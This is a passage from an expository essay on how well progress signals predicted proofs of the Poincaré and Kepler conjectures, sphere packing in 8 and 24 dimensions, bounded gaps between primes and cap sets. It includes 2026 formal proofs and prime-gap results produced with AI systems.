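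By the end of 2006 there were three long accounts of Perelman's work. Kleiner and Lott had expanded their *Notes on Perelman's papers* into a section-by-section commentary. John Morgan and Gang Tian had written a complete proof in *Ricci Flow and the Poincare Conjecture*, which grew into a book of more than 500 pages. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu had published *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture*. Perelman won a Fields Medal that summer. The full geometrization conjecture also needed a theorem about collapsed manifolds, which he had left for a separate paper. Other mathematicians were still publishing proofs of that theorem in 2009, including the one in *Perelman's collapsing theorem for 3-manifolds*.

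In September 2026 two teams released formal proofs of the Poincaré conjecture in Lean. One team, which included Chow, a co-author of the 1998 survey, followed the original route through surgery and extinction (Qin, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*). The other team, made up of mathematicians and AI agents, worked mainly from Morgan and Tian's book and finished most of the work within half a month, according to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026).

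### What geometers expected

Perelman's papers match the missing steps of 1998 closely:

| Step in Hamilton's programme | Position in 1998 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive Ricci curvature leads to a round shape | Hamilton proved it in 1982 | Perelman used it |
| Rule out the cigar | Hamilton had outlined an approach | Perelman did it by another method, November 2002 |
| Perform surgery in three dimensions | Hamilton had an argument for some four-dimensional manifolds | Perelman did it, March 2003 |
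| Describe flows that run for ever | Hamilton had done it for bounded curvature | Perelman bypassed it for the Poincaré conjecture, July 2003 |

Perelman's proof also relied on specific earlier results, most of them Hamilton's, which he listed in the introduction to his first paper. They included a theorem on when magnified pictures of a singularity converge to a limit, an estimate that any negative curvature becomes relatively small where the total curvature is large, and the Harnack inequality for manifolds without negative curvature. The warning time was about twenty years, measured from Hamilton's 1982 theorem.

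Yet few people outside the programme seem to have expected it to succeed soon. In 2000 Milnor described the part of Thurston's conjecture that contains Poincaré's as "wide open". He listed eight papers as representative attacks on the Poincaré conjecture. None of them used the Ricci flow, and one was about algorithms for disproving the conjecture. He did not add a section on Hamilton's method until 2004. According to the Clay Institute's history, which MacTutor reproduces, progress had come to a standstill by 2000 and nobody could tell whether the conjecture was true. It calls Perelman's announcement "a huge surprise".

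That history was written after the proof, and "standstill" is probably too strong. Hamilton published major results on singularities, surgery and long-running flows between 1993 and 1999, and Cao and Chow reported "much progress" on both parts of the programme. Their survey is better evidence of what specialists thought at the time, though they worked in the field and had reason to be hopeful. They did not predict when the programme would succeed. Hamilton recalled in 2022 that reaching the Poincaré conjecture had "seemed nearly impossible" when he began, and that Shing-Tung Yau, later one of the programme's main supporters, had at first thought him a madman.

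The missing steps were also a poor guide to how much work remained. No number measured progress, as one does when successive papers improve a bound. The cigar was either possible or impossible, and a geometer who had failed for five years to exclude it had no way to show that the sixth year would go differently. Watching for a proof of the Harnack-type inequality would not have helped either, because Perelman reached the goal without it.

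Valentin Poénaru had also published a topological programme for the Poincaré conjecture, and Michael Anderson was pursuing geometrization through a different equation for the metric. Hamilton's programme had a better record of new theorems than either. In 1982 he used his flow to prove that a three-dimensional manifold with positive Ricci curvature must be a sphere or a simple quotient of one, which nobody had been able to show before, and work on the flow kept producing results for another seventeen years. On that evidence, a careful reader of the 1998 survey might have put the chance of a proof within ten years at perhaps 10 or 20%, several times what Ribet's theorem had justified for Fermat. That reader would still have been surprised to see a proof four years later.

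## The Kepler conjecture and sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

For almost eighty years, mathematicians had a number that measured how close they were to proving the Kepler conjecture, which they never had for the Poincaré conjecture. Extrapolating that number in 1993 would have predicted a date for the proof that was more than 150 years too late.

In a 1611 booklet about why snowflakes have six sides, Johannes Kepler described the way people pile cannonballs, with each ball resting in a hollow of the layer below, and asserted that no other arrangement would fit more balls into the same container. This packing has a density of π/√18, meaning that the balls fill about 74.05% of the space. The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser.

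Gauss proved in 1831 that no lattice packing, in which the sphere centres form a single regularly repeating grid, is denser than Kepler's. His proof did not cover irregular packings, which nobody can describe with a finite list of numbers. In 1976 John Milnor called the situation "scandalous", because mathematicians had presumably known the right answer since Gauss and lacked only a proof.

### The record of upper bounds

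An upper bound is a proof that no packing has a density above a certain number. A bound of π/√18 would be the conjecture itself. Hales (1998), in *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*, lists the bounds that mathematicians had proved by then:

| Year | Author | Upper bound | Distance from 0.7405 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1919 | Blichfeldt | 0.884 | 0.144 |
| 1929 | Blichfeldt | 0.835 | 0.095 |
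| 1947 | Rankin | 0.828 | 0.088 |
| 1958 | Rogers | 0.7797 | 0.0392 |
| 1986 | Lindsey | 0.77844 | 0.0380 |
| 1988 | Muder | 0.77836 | 0.0379 |
| 1993 | Muder | 0.7731 | 0.0326 |

Between 1958 and 1993 the upper bound on packing density fell by 0.0066, or about 0.00019 a year. At that pace the remaining 0.0326 would have taken about 170 more years, putting a proof in the 2160s. Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. The projection depends heavily on the starting year. The same calculation made in 1958, using the pace since 1919, would have given a date of about 1973.

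A bigger problem with the extrapolation was that the method behind the recent bounds could not reach the target. Rogers and Muder both worked with Voronoi cells. The Voronoi cell of a ball is the region of points closer to its centre than to any other centre. If every cell has volume at least V, no packing can be denser than the ball's volume divided by V. In Kepler's packing every cell is a rhombic dodecahedron. For a ball of radius 1, which has volume 4.189, this cell has volume 5.657, giving a density of 0.7405. But in an irregular packing a single ball can have a regular dodecahedron as its cell, with a volume of only 5.550, which gives 0.755. Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space, so no packing has only these cells, but an argument that treats cells one at a time cannot rule out such a packing. No refinement of such arguments could have lowered the bound below 0.755. This is a barrier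 in the sense used earlier, and specialists knew about it.

### Fejes Tóth's reduction and Hales's proof

The Hungarian geometer László Fejes Tóth proposed a way round it in 1953. A ball with an unusually small cell must have neighbours with larger ones, so he took a weighted average over a group of up to 13 cells. He showed that the Kepler conjecture follows if this average is never less than the volume of the rhombic dodecahedron. This reduced a problem about infinitely many balls to one about a small cluster, with finitely many variables. In 1964 he suggested that computers might one day handle it, but added that "we are far from attempting to determine the exact minimum".

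Hales began trying other ways of dividing up space around 1989. He first cut space into tetrahedra with ball centres at their corners, but he had little hope of finishing the calculations and put the project aside. In 1994 he returned to it with a hybrid of those tetrahedra and Voronoi cells. The pieces around each ball form a star-shaped region, and he gave each region a score. The conjecture would follow if no region could score above a certain limit.

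Hales described the pattern of balls around a centre as a map drawn on a sphere, with a dot for each nearby ball and lines joining some of the dots. A computer listed about 5,000 maps that a counterexample could have. For each map, he had to show that no placement of the balls scored above the limit. Each of these problems had nearly 150 variables and nonlinear constraints, and most researchers regarded general problems of that kind and size as hopeless.

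Hales and Ferguson replaced the curved constraints with weaker straight ones. For example, to show that x + y cannot reach 3 when x² + y² is at most 1, it is enough to notice that x and y are each at most 1, so x + y is at most 2. The weaker constraints allow every point that the original ones allow, and some others, so a bound proved under them also holds under the originals. Linear programming is a standard way to find the maximum of a quantity under straight constraints, and it is fast even with many variables. Hales and Ferguson used nearly 100,000 linear programs, typically with 100 to 200 variables and 1,000 to 2,000 constraints each. A first round left fewer than 100 maps. They eliminated these one by one, splitting a map into smaller cases when a single program could not rule it out.

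The warning time was 45 years, counting from Fejes Tóth's reduction, but the last four years gave much clearer signs that a proof was coming than the first forty. By the summer of 1996 Hales was lecturing on a detailed strategy for the whole proof. He had proved the required bound for maps made entirely of triangles, and Ferguson's thesis settled another major step. Hales used Rogers's way of cutting up Voronoi cells and credited Muder's influence, but he did not need their numerical bounds.

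### Hsiang's claim and the referees

Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which he published in 1993. Hales published explicit counterexamples to parts of the argument in 1994, and other specialists found serious gaps. In 1997 Muder wrote that the community had reached a consensus that "no one buys it". Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the research area "became toxic" for a few years.

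Hsiang's claim suggested that the problem was solved when it wasn't, and its collapse may have made the approach look worse than it was. Lagarias, in *Bounds for Local Density of Sphere Packings and the Kepler Conjecture*, points out that Fejes Tóth, Hsiang and Hales all relied on the same basic idea, an inequality about the density near one ball. An observer who judged that idea less likely to succeed after 1994 would have been revising their estimate in the wrong direction.

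The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales and Ferguson's proof to twelve referees, who eventually gave up from exhaustion. Their leader, László's son Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The full proof appeared in 2006, almost eight years after submission.

In January 2003 Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. A large international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 person-years of work. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the result. The team used a simpler partition of space than the 1998 proof, one that Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007, and reduced the conjecture to an inequality about a fixed ball in a packing of balls of radius 1. Every other ball whose centre is at a distance t between 2 and 2.52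 from the fixed ball's centre scores (2.52 − t)/0.52, so a ball that touches the fixed one scores 1 and a ball at 2.52 scores 0. The inequality is that the total score is never more than 12.

In Kepler's packing each ball touches twelve others, so the total is 12. If thirteen balls were all at distance t, the inequality would force t to be at least 2.04, since 13 × 0.48/0.52 = 12, so they could not all touch the central ball. The inequality therefore strengthens Isaac Newton's claim that only twelve balls could touch a central one, which he made in a dispute with David Gregory, who thought thirteen might fit.

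Checking the nearly one thousand auxiliary inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Along the way the team corrected hundreds of small errors, and Hales repaired a more serious one in the 1998 proof. The referees' remaining doubt was reasonable, even though the theorem and the general method were right.

### One missing function in 8 and 24 dimensions

A ball in any number of dimensions is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre. In eight dimensions, each point has eight coordinates. Good packings in high dimensions are hard even to guess, but there are exceptional ones in dimensions 8 and 24.

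The densest sphere packing in eight dimensions is the E₈ lattice. It is built from a checkerboard pattern of all points whose coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum. Neighbouring points are √2 apart. The pattern has holes, such as the point whose coordinates are all ½, which in n dimensions is √(n/4) from the nearest points. That is too close to fit another ball when n is less than 8. When n = 8 the distance is √2, so a second copy of the pattern fits exactly into the holes, giving a density of π⁴/384, or about 0.2537. The Leech lattice, found in 1967, is the counterpart in 24 dimensions, with density π¹²/12!, or about 0.00193.

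In 2003, Cohn and Elkies's *New upper bounds on sphere packings I* introduced a method for bounding packing density from above without dividing space into cells. The method uses a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which measures how much of each wave f contains. If f(0) = f̂(0) = 1, f̂ is never negative, and f is never positive at distances of r or more from the origin, then no packing has a density greater than the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

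The proof is short for a lattice packing of balls of radius r/2. Let V be the volume of space per ball. The Poisson summation formula equates the sum of f over the lattice to 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a related lattice. Every lattice point except the origin is at least r away from it, so its term on the left is zero or negative, and the left side is at most f(0) = 1. Every term on the right is zero or positive, so the right side is at least f̂(0)/V = 1/V. Hence V is at least 1, as claimed. A slightly longer argument covers all packings.

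The theorem gives a bound for every suitable f, and the difficulty is to find one with r as small as possible. Cohn and Elkies searched by computer. In eight dimensions their bound was 1.000001 times the density of E₈, where the best earlier one had been 1.012 times. In 24 dimensions the factor fell from 1.272 to 1.0007. Later calculations closed the gap further, as the figures in Cohn (2016), in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing*, show:

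| Dimension | Densest known packing | Best computed bound | Excess of the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.740480 | 0.779747 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 0.616850 | 0.647705 | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.253670 | 0.253670 | under 0.00001% |
| 12 | 0.049454 | 0.083776 | 69% |
| 16 | 0.014708 | 0.025194 | 71% |
| 24 | 0.00192957 | 0.00192957 | under 0.00001% |

The proof also shows what a perfect f would look like. Equality requires every discarded term to be zero, so f and f̂ must both vanish at every distance that occurs between points of the lattice. For E₈ these distances are √2, √4, √6 and so on. The function f crosses zero at √2 and can only touch zero after that, without crossing it. Cohn and Stephen Miller calculated such "magic functions" to fifty decimal places. Only a proof that they existed was missing, but it is very hard to control the zeros of a function and its Fourier transform at the same time,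 a difficulty that also lies behind Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

In *The work of Maryna Viazovska*, Cohn (2022) remembers thinking in 1999, when he and Elkies proposed the method, that they had almost solved the problem. At first he worried that someone else would find an easy solution, but later he feared that nobody would solve it in his lifetime. Hales felt "that it would take a Ramanujan to find it".

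### Viazovska's function

Maryna Viazovska, who was still at secondary school in 1999, posted a proof for eight dimensions on 14 March 2016. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (Viazovska, 2016) gives the magic function explicitly, using modular forms, the highly symmetric functions that Wiles had matched with elliptic curves.

Number theorists had hoped since 2003 that modular forms would help, but nobody knew how to turn one into the right kind of function. Viazovska built the function from bell curves. In eight dimensions the Fourier transform of the bell curve e^(−πt|x|²) is t⁻⁴e^(−π|x|²/t), which is another bell curve with t replaced by 1/t. So the transform of a weighted combination of bell curves is another such combination, with the weights rearranged in a predictable way. Modular forms have a symmetry that relates their values at t and 1/t. By taking the weights from suitable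 modular forms and their close relatives, Viazovska made one combination that equals its own Fourier transform and another that equals minus its own transform. The magic function combines the two.

She also had to put the zeros in the right places. Beyond distance √2, both blends are equal to

sin²(π|x|²/2) × (an integral of the weights).

The squared sine has a double zero, where it vanishes without changing sign, whenever |x|² is an even number. This gives the required zeros at √4, √6 and so on. At √2 the integral becomes infinite and cancels one order of the double zero, so the magic function changes sign there. At the origin the integral cancels the zero completely. The remaining conditions on the signs of f and f̂ reduce to two inequalities between modular forms along a line.

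A week later, on 21 March, Cohn, Abhinav Kumar, Miller, Danylo Radchenko and Viazovska posted *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24*. They used the same construction as in dimension 8, but the Leech lattice has no points at distance √2, so they needed a function whose first zero was at 2 and different modular forms to build it from.

Mathematicians understood and accepted the eight-dimensional proof within days, whereas Hales's had taken years to referee. Formalising it was also much faster. In March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska started a project that produced a detailed plan and about 20,000 lines of Lean. In February 2026 Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., completed the formal proof in five days, adding about 60,000 lines (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). Math, Inc. announced in *Completing the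 formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) that the formal proof for 24 dimensions was also complete.

### When a near-match is a warning

In 1993 the best upper bound in three dimensions was 4.4% above Kepler's density. The computed bound in four dimensions was similar, at 5.0% above the best packing, but eight years after Viazovska's proof, Cohn (2024), in *From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation*, described a rigorous solution in four dimensions as "far out of reach". The outcomes differed because the three-dimensional problem had a finite calculation that computers could carry out and nobody had one for four dimensions, not because of the size of the gap.

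Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) have since presented a proof for four dimensions in *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture*. They argue that every Voronoi cell around a ball of radius 1 has volume at least 8, which is enough in four dimensions even though the matching argument fails in three. They treat balls with up to 22, exactly 23 and exactly 24 touching neighbours separately, and Lean has checked some of the calculations. The paper is more than 140 pages long and has received far less scrutiny than Hales's proof. If it is correct, the gap between the bounds once again did not reflect progress toward the solution.

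The match in 8 and 24 dimensions was much better evidence, partly because it was closer. The gap also kept shrinking as the calculations improved, whereas in 16 dimensions, where the pattern suggests r² = 3, the calculations settle at about 3.0253. Cohn and Triantafillou (2019), in *Dual linear programming bounds for sphere packing via modular forms*, later proved that no choice of function brings the bound near the best known packing in 12, 16, 20, 28 or 32 dimensions. A similar method had already given the exact number of balls that can touch a central one in 8 and 24 dimensions. The method also specified the missing function in detail, including the location of every zero.

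So a reader of the 2003 paper had good reason to think that a proof by this route existed, but its timing was much harder to predict. A one-in-three chance of a proof within ten years might have been a reasonable estimate, higher than the odds suggested earlier for the Poincaré conjecture in 1998. The proof took thirteen years. The comparable moment for Kepler's conjecture was the summer of 1996, when much of Hales's plan was in print and the remaining steps were mostly large calculations. A 50% chance of a proof within five years would have been a fair estimate then, despite Hsiang's disputed earlier proof.

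The two-dimensional case suggests that a near-match between an upper bound and the density of a known packing is a poor guide to when a proof that they are equal will follow. The hexagonal packing of discs has density 0.9069, and the Cohn–Elkies bound agrees with it to at least eight decimal places. Mathematicians proved long ago, by other means, that this packing is the best. Cohn and Elkies conjectured in 2003 that a magic function, which would make the bound match the density exactly, exists in two dimensions as well as in 8 and 24. Nobody had found the two-dimensional function when Cohn wrote about Viazovska's work in 2022.

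## Bounded gaps between primes

In 2005 Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım nearly proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number. Any improvement to one number in their argument, however small, would have completed the proof, so they were about as close as Cohn and Elkies had been to proving which sphere packing is densest in eight dimensions. Yitang Zhang, a lecturer almost unknown among specialists, made a sufficient improvement in 2013.

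Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, the average gap between neighbouring primes is about ln x, the natural logarithm of x. This is about 14 near a million and 230 near 10¹⁰⁰. Individual gaps vary a great deal, and the twin prime conjecture is that a gap of 2 occurs infinitely often. Computers have counted more than 808 trillion twin prime pairs below 10¹⁸, but such counts, like the Collatz searches, cannot settle the question. In 1912 Edmund Landau listed the conjecture among four problems he considered beyond the methods of the time.

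A weaker question is whether any gap size occurs infinitely often. If none did, every gap beyond some point would exceed 100, every gap beyond a later point would exceed 1,000, and so on. Nobody could rule this out until 2013.

### Gaps as a fraction of the average

Mathematicians first tracked the smallest gap proven to occur infinitely often, as a fraction of the average gap. This fraction started at 1 because some gaps must be no larger than the average.

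| Year | Author | Fraction of the average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | Erdős | slightly below 1 |
| 1966 | Bombieri and Davenport | 0.4665 |
| 1977 | Huxley | 0.4425 |
| 1988 | Maier | 0.2484 |
| 2004 | Goldston and Yıldırım | 0.0858 |
| 2005 | Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım | 0 |

Bombieri and Davenport relied on a theorem about how evenly the primes are spread, which Bombieri had proved a year earlier. Helmut Maier found stretches of the number line where primes are about 1.78 times as dense as usual and applied Huxley's method there, which divided Huxley's fraction by 1.78. Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced in 2003 that they had lowered the fraction to 0, then withdrew the proof because of an error. They repaired the proof in 2005 with János Pintz.

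A record of 0 means that gaps smaller than any chosen fraction of the average occur infinitely often, but those gaps could still grow without limit. For example, near a number with a million digits the average gap is about 2.3 million, and a gap of about 1,500, the square root of that average, is less than a thousandth of it. The record could go no lower, but it was still unknown whether infinitely many gaps were smaller than some fixed number.

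### The Goldston–Pintz–Yıldırım sieve

Adding a fixed set of offsets, such as 0, 2 and 6, to a whole number n gives n, n + 2 and n + 6. If at least two of these are prime for infinitely many n, then infinitely many gaps between primes are at most 6. The set has to be admissible, which means that no single prime divides at least one of the resulting numbers for every n. The set 0, 2, 4 fails because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.

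Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım looked for pairs of primes indirectly:

1. Give every n between x and 2x a weight that is never negative and tends to be large when none of the entries has small prime factors.
2. Calculate the weighted average number of primes among the entries.
3. If the average is more than 1, some n must have at least two prime entries.

With equal weights, three numbers at fixed offsets near 10¹⁰⁰ would include about 3/230, or 0.013, primes on average. The weights have to raise that average above 1. Each weight is the square of a sum over the divisors, up to some limit R, of the product of the three numbers, and a larger R makes the weights favor primes more strongly. But squaring the sum multiplies pairs of divisors, so the calculation requires knowing how many primes leave a given remainder when divided by numbers as large as R².

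Primes are spread fairly evenly among the possible remainders when divided by a given number. Of the 168 primes below 1,000, 40 end in 1, 42 in 3, 46 in 7 and 38 in 9. The primes have level of distribution θ if those up to x are evenly spread, on average, for divisors up to about x^θ. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 established level ½, and even the generalised Riemann hypothesis would give no more. Elliott and Halberstam conjectured in 1968 that every level below 1 holds.

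For k offsets, the weighted average comes to

k/(k + 2ℓ + 1) × (2ℓ + 1)/(ℓ + 1) × θ,

where ℓ is a whole number that adjusts the shape of the weights. With k = 7 and ℓ = 1 this is 1.05θ, which is above 1 if θ is more than 20/21. The set 0, 2, 6, 8, 12, 18, 20 is admissible, so a level that high would mean that gaps of at most 20 recur for ever. At level ½ the same choice gives only 0.525. Taking k = 10,000 and ℓ = 50 raises it to 0.98, and larger choices bring it closer and closer to 2θ. At level ½ the limit is exactly 1, and the average never gets there.

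A total just under 1 was enough for the 2005 theorem because Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım also counted primes elsewhere in a short window around the entries. A window 1% as long as the average gap adds about 0.01 to the total, which pushes it over 1 when k is large. Proving bounded gaps by this method required a level of distribution above ½, by any margin.

### How Zhang crossed one half

Between 1986 and 1989, Enrico Bombieri, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec had already gone beyond level ½ in restricted settings. They proved that primes are evenly spread among remainders for some larger divisors, up to level 4/7 for certain weighted averages. Their theorems kept the remainder the same as the divisor changed, but in the 2005 sieve the remainder depends on the divisor, so the theorems did not apply.

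In a 2008 paper, Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz narrowed what remained to be proved. They showed that the sieve still works if it uses only smooth divisors, which have no large prime factors, so a suitable extension of a Bombieri–Friedlander–Iwaniec theorem would give bounded gaps.

Smooth numbers help because they split into factors of almost any chosen size. For example, 30,030 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13, which can be written as 165 × 182, while 30,029 is prime and cannot be split. Splitting the divisor turns an intractable error term into sums over two smaller variables, and deep results about exponential sums show that most of the terms in these sums cancel.

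Yitang Zhang, then a 58-year-old lecturer at the University of New Hampshire with very few publications, submitted a proof of bounded gaps between primes to the *Annals of Mathematics* in April 2013. *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type, and bounded gaps between primes* (Polymath, 2014) reports that Zhang raised the level of distribution for smooth divisors from ½ to ½ + 1/584. For primes near 10¹⁰⁰, this extends the range of divisors by a factor of only about 1.5.

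The bound is large because the margin is small. At Zhang's level the weighted average can approach 1.0034, and by the formula above it passes 1 only with about 340,000 offsets or more. Restricting the sieve to smooth divisors further raises the number needed, and Zhang used 3.5 million. The first 3.5 million primes above 3.5 million are a simple admissible choice. They span slightly less than 60 million, and Zhang stated the bound as 70 million.

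The journal accepted the paper within five weeks. Friedlander wrote in *Prime Numbers*, an article for the American Mathematical Society, that the result "created a sensation in the number theory community".

### From 70 million to 246

On 4 June 2013 Tao proposed an open online collaboration, Polymath8, to lower the bound. Participants found narrower sets of offsets, better weights and higher levels of distribution, and these improvements could be combined. By 14 June the bound was 250,000, according to the AMS's *Narrowing the Gap* (2013). Polymath8's *Bounded gaps between primes* reports that the first phase, Polymath8a, raised the level of distribution for smooth divisors to ½ + 7/300 and ended with a bound of 4,680.

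In November 2013 James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, reduced the bound to 600 without using Zhang's theorem. Tao found the same idea independently at about the same time. In the 2005 sieve, the contribution of a divisor depends only on its total size. Maynard split each divisor into one part for each of the k entries and let the contribution depend on the size of every part, so he could choose a function of k variables instead of one.

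With the best such function, the weighted average is θM/2, where M depends only on k, the number of offsets. At level ½, M must exceed 4 to give bounded gaps. The older weights give values of M that approach 4 but never reach it, a limit that Gong (2026), in *Small gaps between primes*, calls a theoretical bottleneck. With Maynard's weights, M grows without bound, roughly like the logarithm of k. Any level above 0 is therefore enough for bounded gaps, and the 1965 theorem is more than sufficient.

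*Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) lists values that M is known to exceed, including 2.007 for 5 offsets, 3.128 for 20 and 3.937 for 50. The first value above 4 is for 54 offsets. Maynard used 105 offsets, and the narrowest admissible set of that size is 600 wide, which gave his bound of 600. For k offsets, M cannot exceed k ln k/(k − 1), which is about 3.99 when k is 50, so the second phase, Polymath8b, had to modify the method to use 50 offsets. It did so by allowing divisors slightly larger than the usual limit. The narrowest admissible set of 50 offsets is 246 wide, and 246 remained the record for twelve years.

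Between April 2013 and April 2014 the bound fell by a factor of about 285,000. At that rate it would have reached 2 before the end of 2014, a prediction that was at least twelve years too early. By contrast, extrapolating the record for the Kepler conjecture gave a date more than 150 years too late.

### The record in 2026

Zhang's theorem was no longer needed to prove bounded gaps, but it offered higher levels than Maynard had used. Polymath8b found that combining it with Maynard's method did not help with pairs of primes, because the loss from restricting to smooth divisors outweighed the gain from the higher level. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, overcame this problem by using the 1965 theorem for most of the divisors and adding a region where estimates like Zhang's apply. This made 49 offsets sufficient and lowered the bound to 240, the smallest possible improvement.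 Some of the calculations took days, and Stadlmann expected more computing power to lower the bound further.

OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*, dated 30 August 2026, lowered the bound to 186 using 40 offsets. The company's model GPT-6 Astra produced the proof, which relaxed the smoothness condition. The divisors only need factors close to every required size, and small primes from one divisor can make up for a large prime in the other. The proof checker Lean verified the argument, assuming known estimates for exponential sums and some numerical bounds that a separate program verified.

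Weijie Su, an OpenAI researcher and a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Chinese reporter 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that an internal version of the model had reached a bound of 240 on 15 August and 188 soon afterwards. Going from 188 to 186 took the most work. Axiom Math, an AI company, announced 212 on 3 September, and Anthropic followed with 188. *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (Song and Yue, 2026) proved 236. On 4 September, the day Su announced OpenAI's result, *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (Sharifi, 2026) presented another proof by GPT-6 Astra. This proof needed only 39 offsets.

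| Date | Work | Offsets | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| 2013 | Polymath8a | 632 | 4,680 |
| November 2013 | Maynard | 105 | 600 |
| 2014 | Polymath8b | 50 | 246 |
| August 2026 | Stadlmann | 49 | 240 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | 40 | 186 |
| September 2026 | Sharifi | 39 | 182 |

In June 2025 Tao expected better partial results on twin primes within ten years, and they came in fourteen months. Su described the bound of 186 as a real technical advance within the existing framework, but far less important than Zhang's theorem, which had changed what mathematicians thought they could prove.

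### The parity barrier

Even the strongest conjectures about the distribution of primes would not let these methods lower the bound to 2. Under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, M only has to be more than 2. Five offsets achieve this, and the set 0, 2, 6, 8, 12 gives a bound of 12. Under a generalised form of the conjecture, three offsets are enough, and the set 0, 2, 6 gives a bound of 6, the lowest that any sieve of this kind can reach.

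A sieve uses information about how many numbers in a set are divisible by each small number. Some numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, and others have an even number. The two kinds are so evenly mixed that a sieve cannot be used to distinguish a set containing only the first kind from a set containing only the second, which has no primes because a prime has exactly one prime factor. In 1973 Chen Jingrun proved that p + 2 has at most two prime factors for infinitely many primes p, but his sieve did not show whether it had one or two.

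An edited list like Tao's shows the effect on the twin prime conjecture. Suppose someone deletes every n for which n and n + 2 have the same type. About half the numbers remain, and as far as mathematicians can tell, they would pass every test that a sieve applies. None of them is the smaller member of a twin prime pair, because two primes always have the same type.

The same reasoning explains why 6 is the limit. Among n, n + 2 and n + 6 there are three numbers and only two types, so at least two must match. But if we keep only those n for which n + 2 differs in type from both n and n + 6, the only matching pair is n and n + 6. A sieve therefore cannot exclude the possibility that every pair of primes it finds is 6 apart.

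Because of the parity barrier, the fall in the bound from 246 to 182 is weak evidence that a proof of the twin prime conjecture is near. Each improvement makes better use of information that can never bring the bound down to 2, and Su told 韩 that finer numerical optimisation would not overcome the obstacle. The barrier does not rule out a proof by other means.

### Eight years of warning

The warning time was eight years, from the 2005 sieve to Zhang's proof in 2013. The sieve's inventors had stated exactly what was missing, and a 2008 paper gave a route to it through smooth divisors. The problem therefore fits the earlier definition of a programme with one known missing step.

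Specialists were not optimistic. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım wrote in their 2005 paper that they seemed to be within a hair's breadth of bounded gaps, but that any level of distribution above ½ was probably a very deep result. Quanta Magazine's *A New Generation of Mathematicians Pushes Prime Number Barriers* reports that the main body of 1980s work on the level of distribution saw essentially no progress for more than three decades. When Zhang's result became public, the number theorist Andrew Granville said that the leading experts had already tried and failed to make this approach work.

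Their caution was reasonable, though work in the 1980s had shown that ½ was not an absolute limit. An informed observer in 2008 might have given bounded gaps a one-in-five chance of being proved within ten years, the top of the range suggested for the Poincaré conjecture in 1998. Knowing who was working on the problem would not have improved the estimate, since few specialists were watching Zhang.

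That estimate would have considered only one of the two routes that worked. In 2007 Kannan Soundararajan proved that no weights of the 2005 type could succeed at level ½, so progress seemed to depend on knowing more about the primes. Observers took his theorem as a limit on sieves in general, but it did not cover weights that treat each entry separately. Maynard used such weights, and his proof needed only what Bombieri and Vinogradov had proved in 1965 about the spread of primes.

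Nobody could have predicted Zhang's result from a trend, because before 2013 there was no finite bound to extrapolate from. The fraction record had reached 0 in 2005 and could not improve. The best advance signal was the threshold at ½, from which observers could tell what kind of theorem would be enough for bounded gaps, but not when anyone would prove it.

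## Cap sets, the sensitivity conjecture and unit distances

The records on cap sets, the sensitivity conjecture and unit distances had barely moved for decades when short arguments settled the main question in each, in 2016, 2019 and 2026. People working on these problems had no specific number to aim for, unlike specialists on prime gaps, who knew for eight years before Zhang's proof which number they had to improve.

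### Cap sets and the card game SET

The game SET has 81 cards. Each card has four features (number, colour, shading and shape), and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection with no set has 20 cards.

Numbering the values of each feature 0, 1 and 2 turns every card into a list of four numbers, such as 0, 2, 1, 1. Three different cards form a set exactly when their numbers in each position add to a multiple of 3. A version of the game with n features would have 3ⁿ cards, and a cap set is any collection of these cards that contains no set. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be when n is large.

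In 1982 Brown and Buhler proved that the largest cap set's share of the deck shrinks to zero as n grows. Meshulam proved in 1995 that the share is at most 2/n, so with 100 features a cap set has at most a fiftieth of the cards. According to Croot, Lev and Pach's *Progression-free sets in Z₄ⁿ are exponentially small* (2016), nobody improved on this for more than 15 years, despite many efforts. Bateman and Katz's *New Bounds on cap sets* (2011, journal version 2012) then improved it, but only by replacing the n in Meshulam's bound with a slightly higher power of n.

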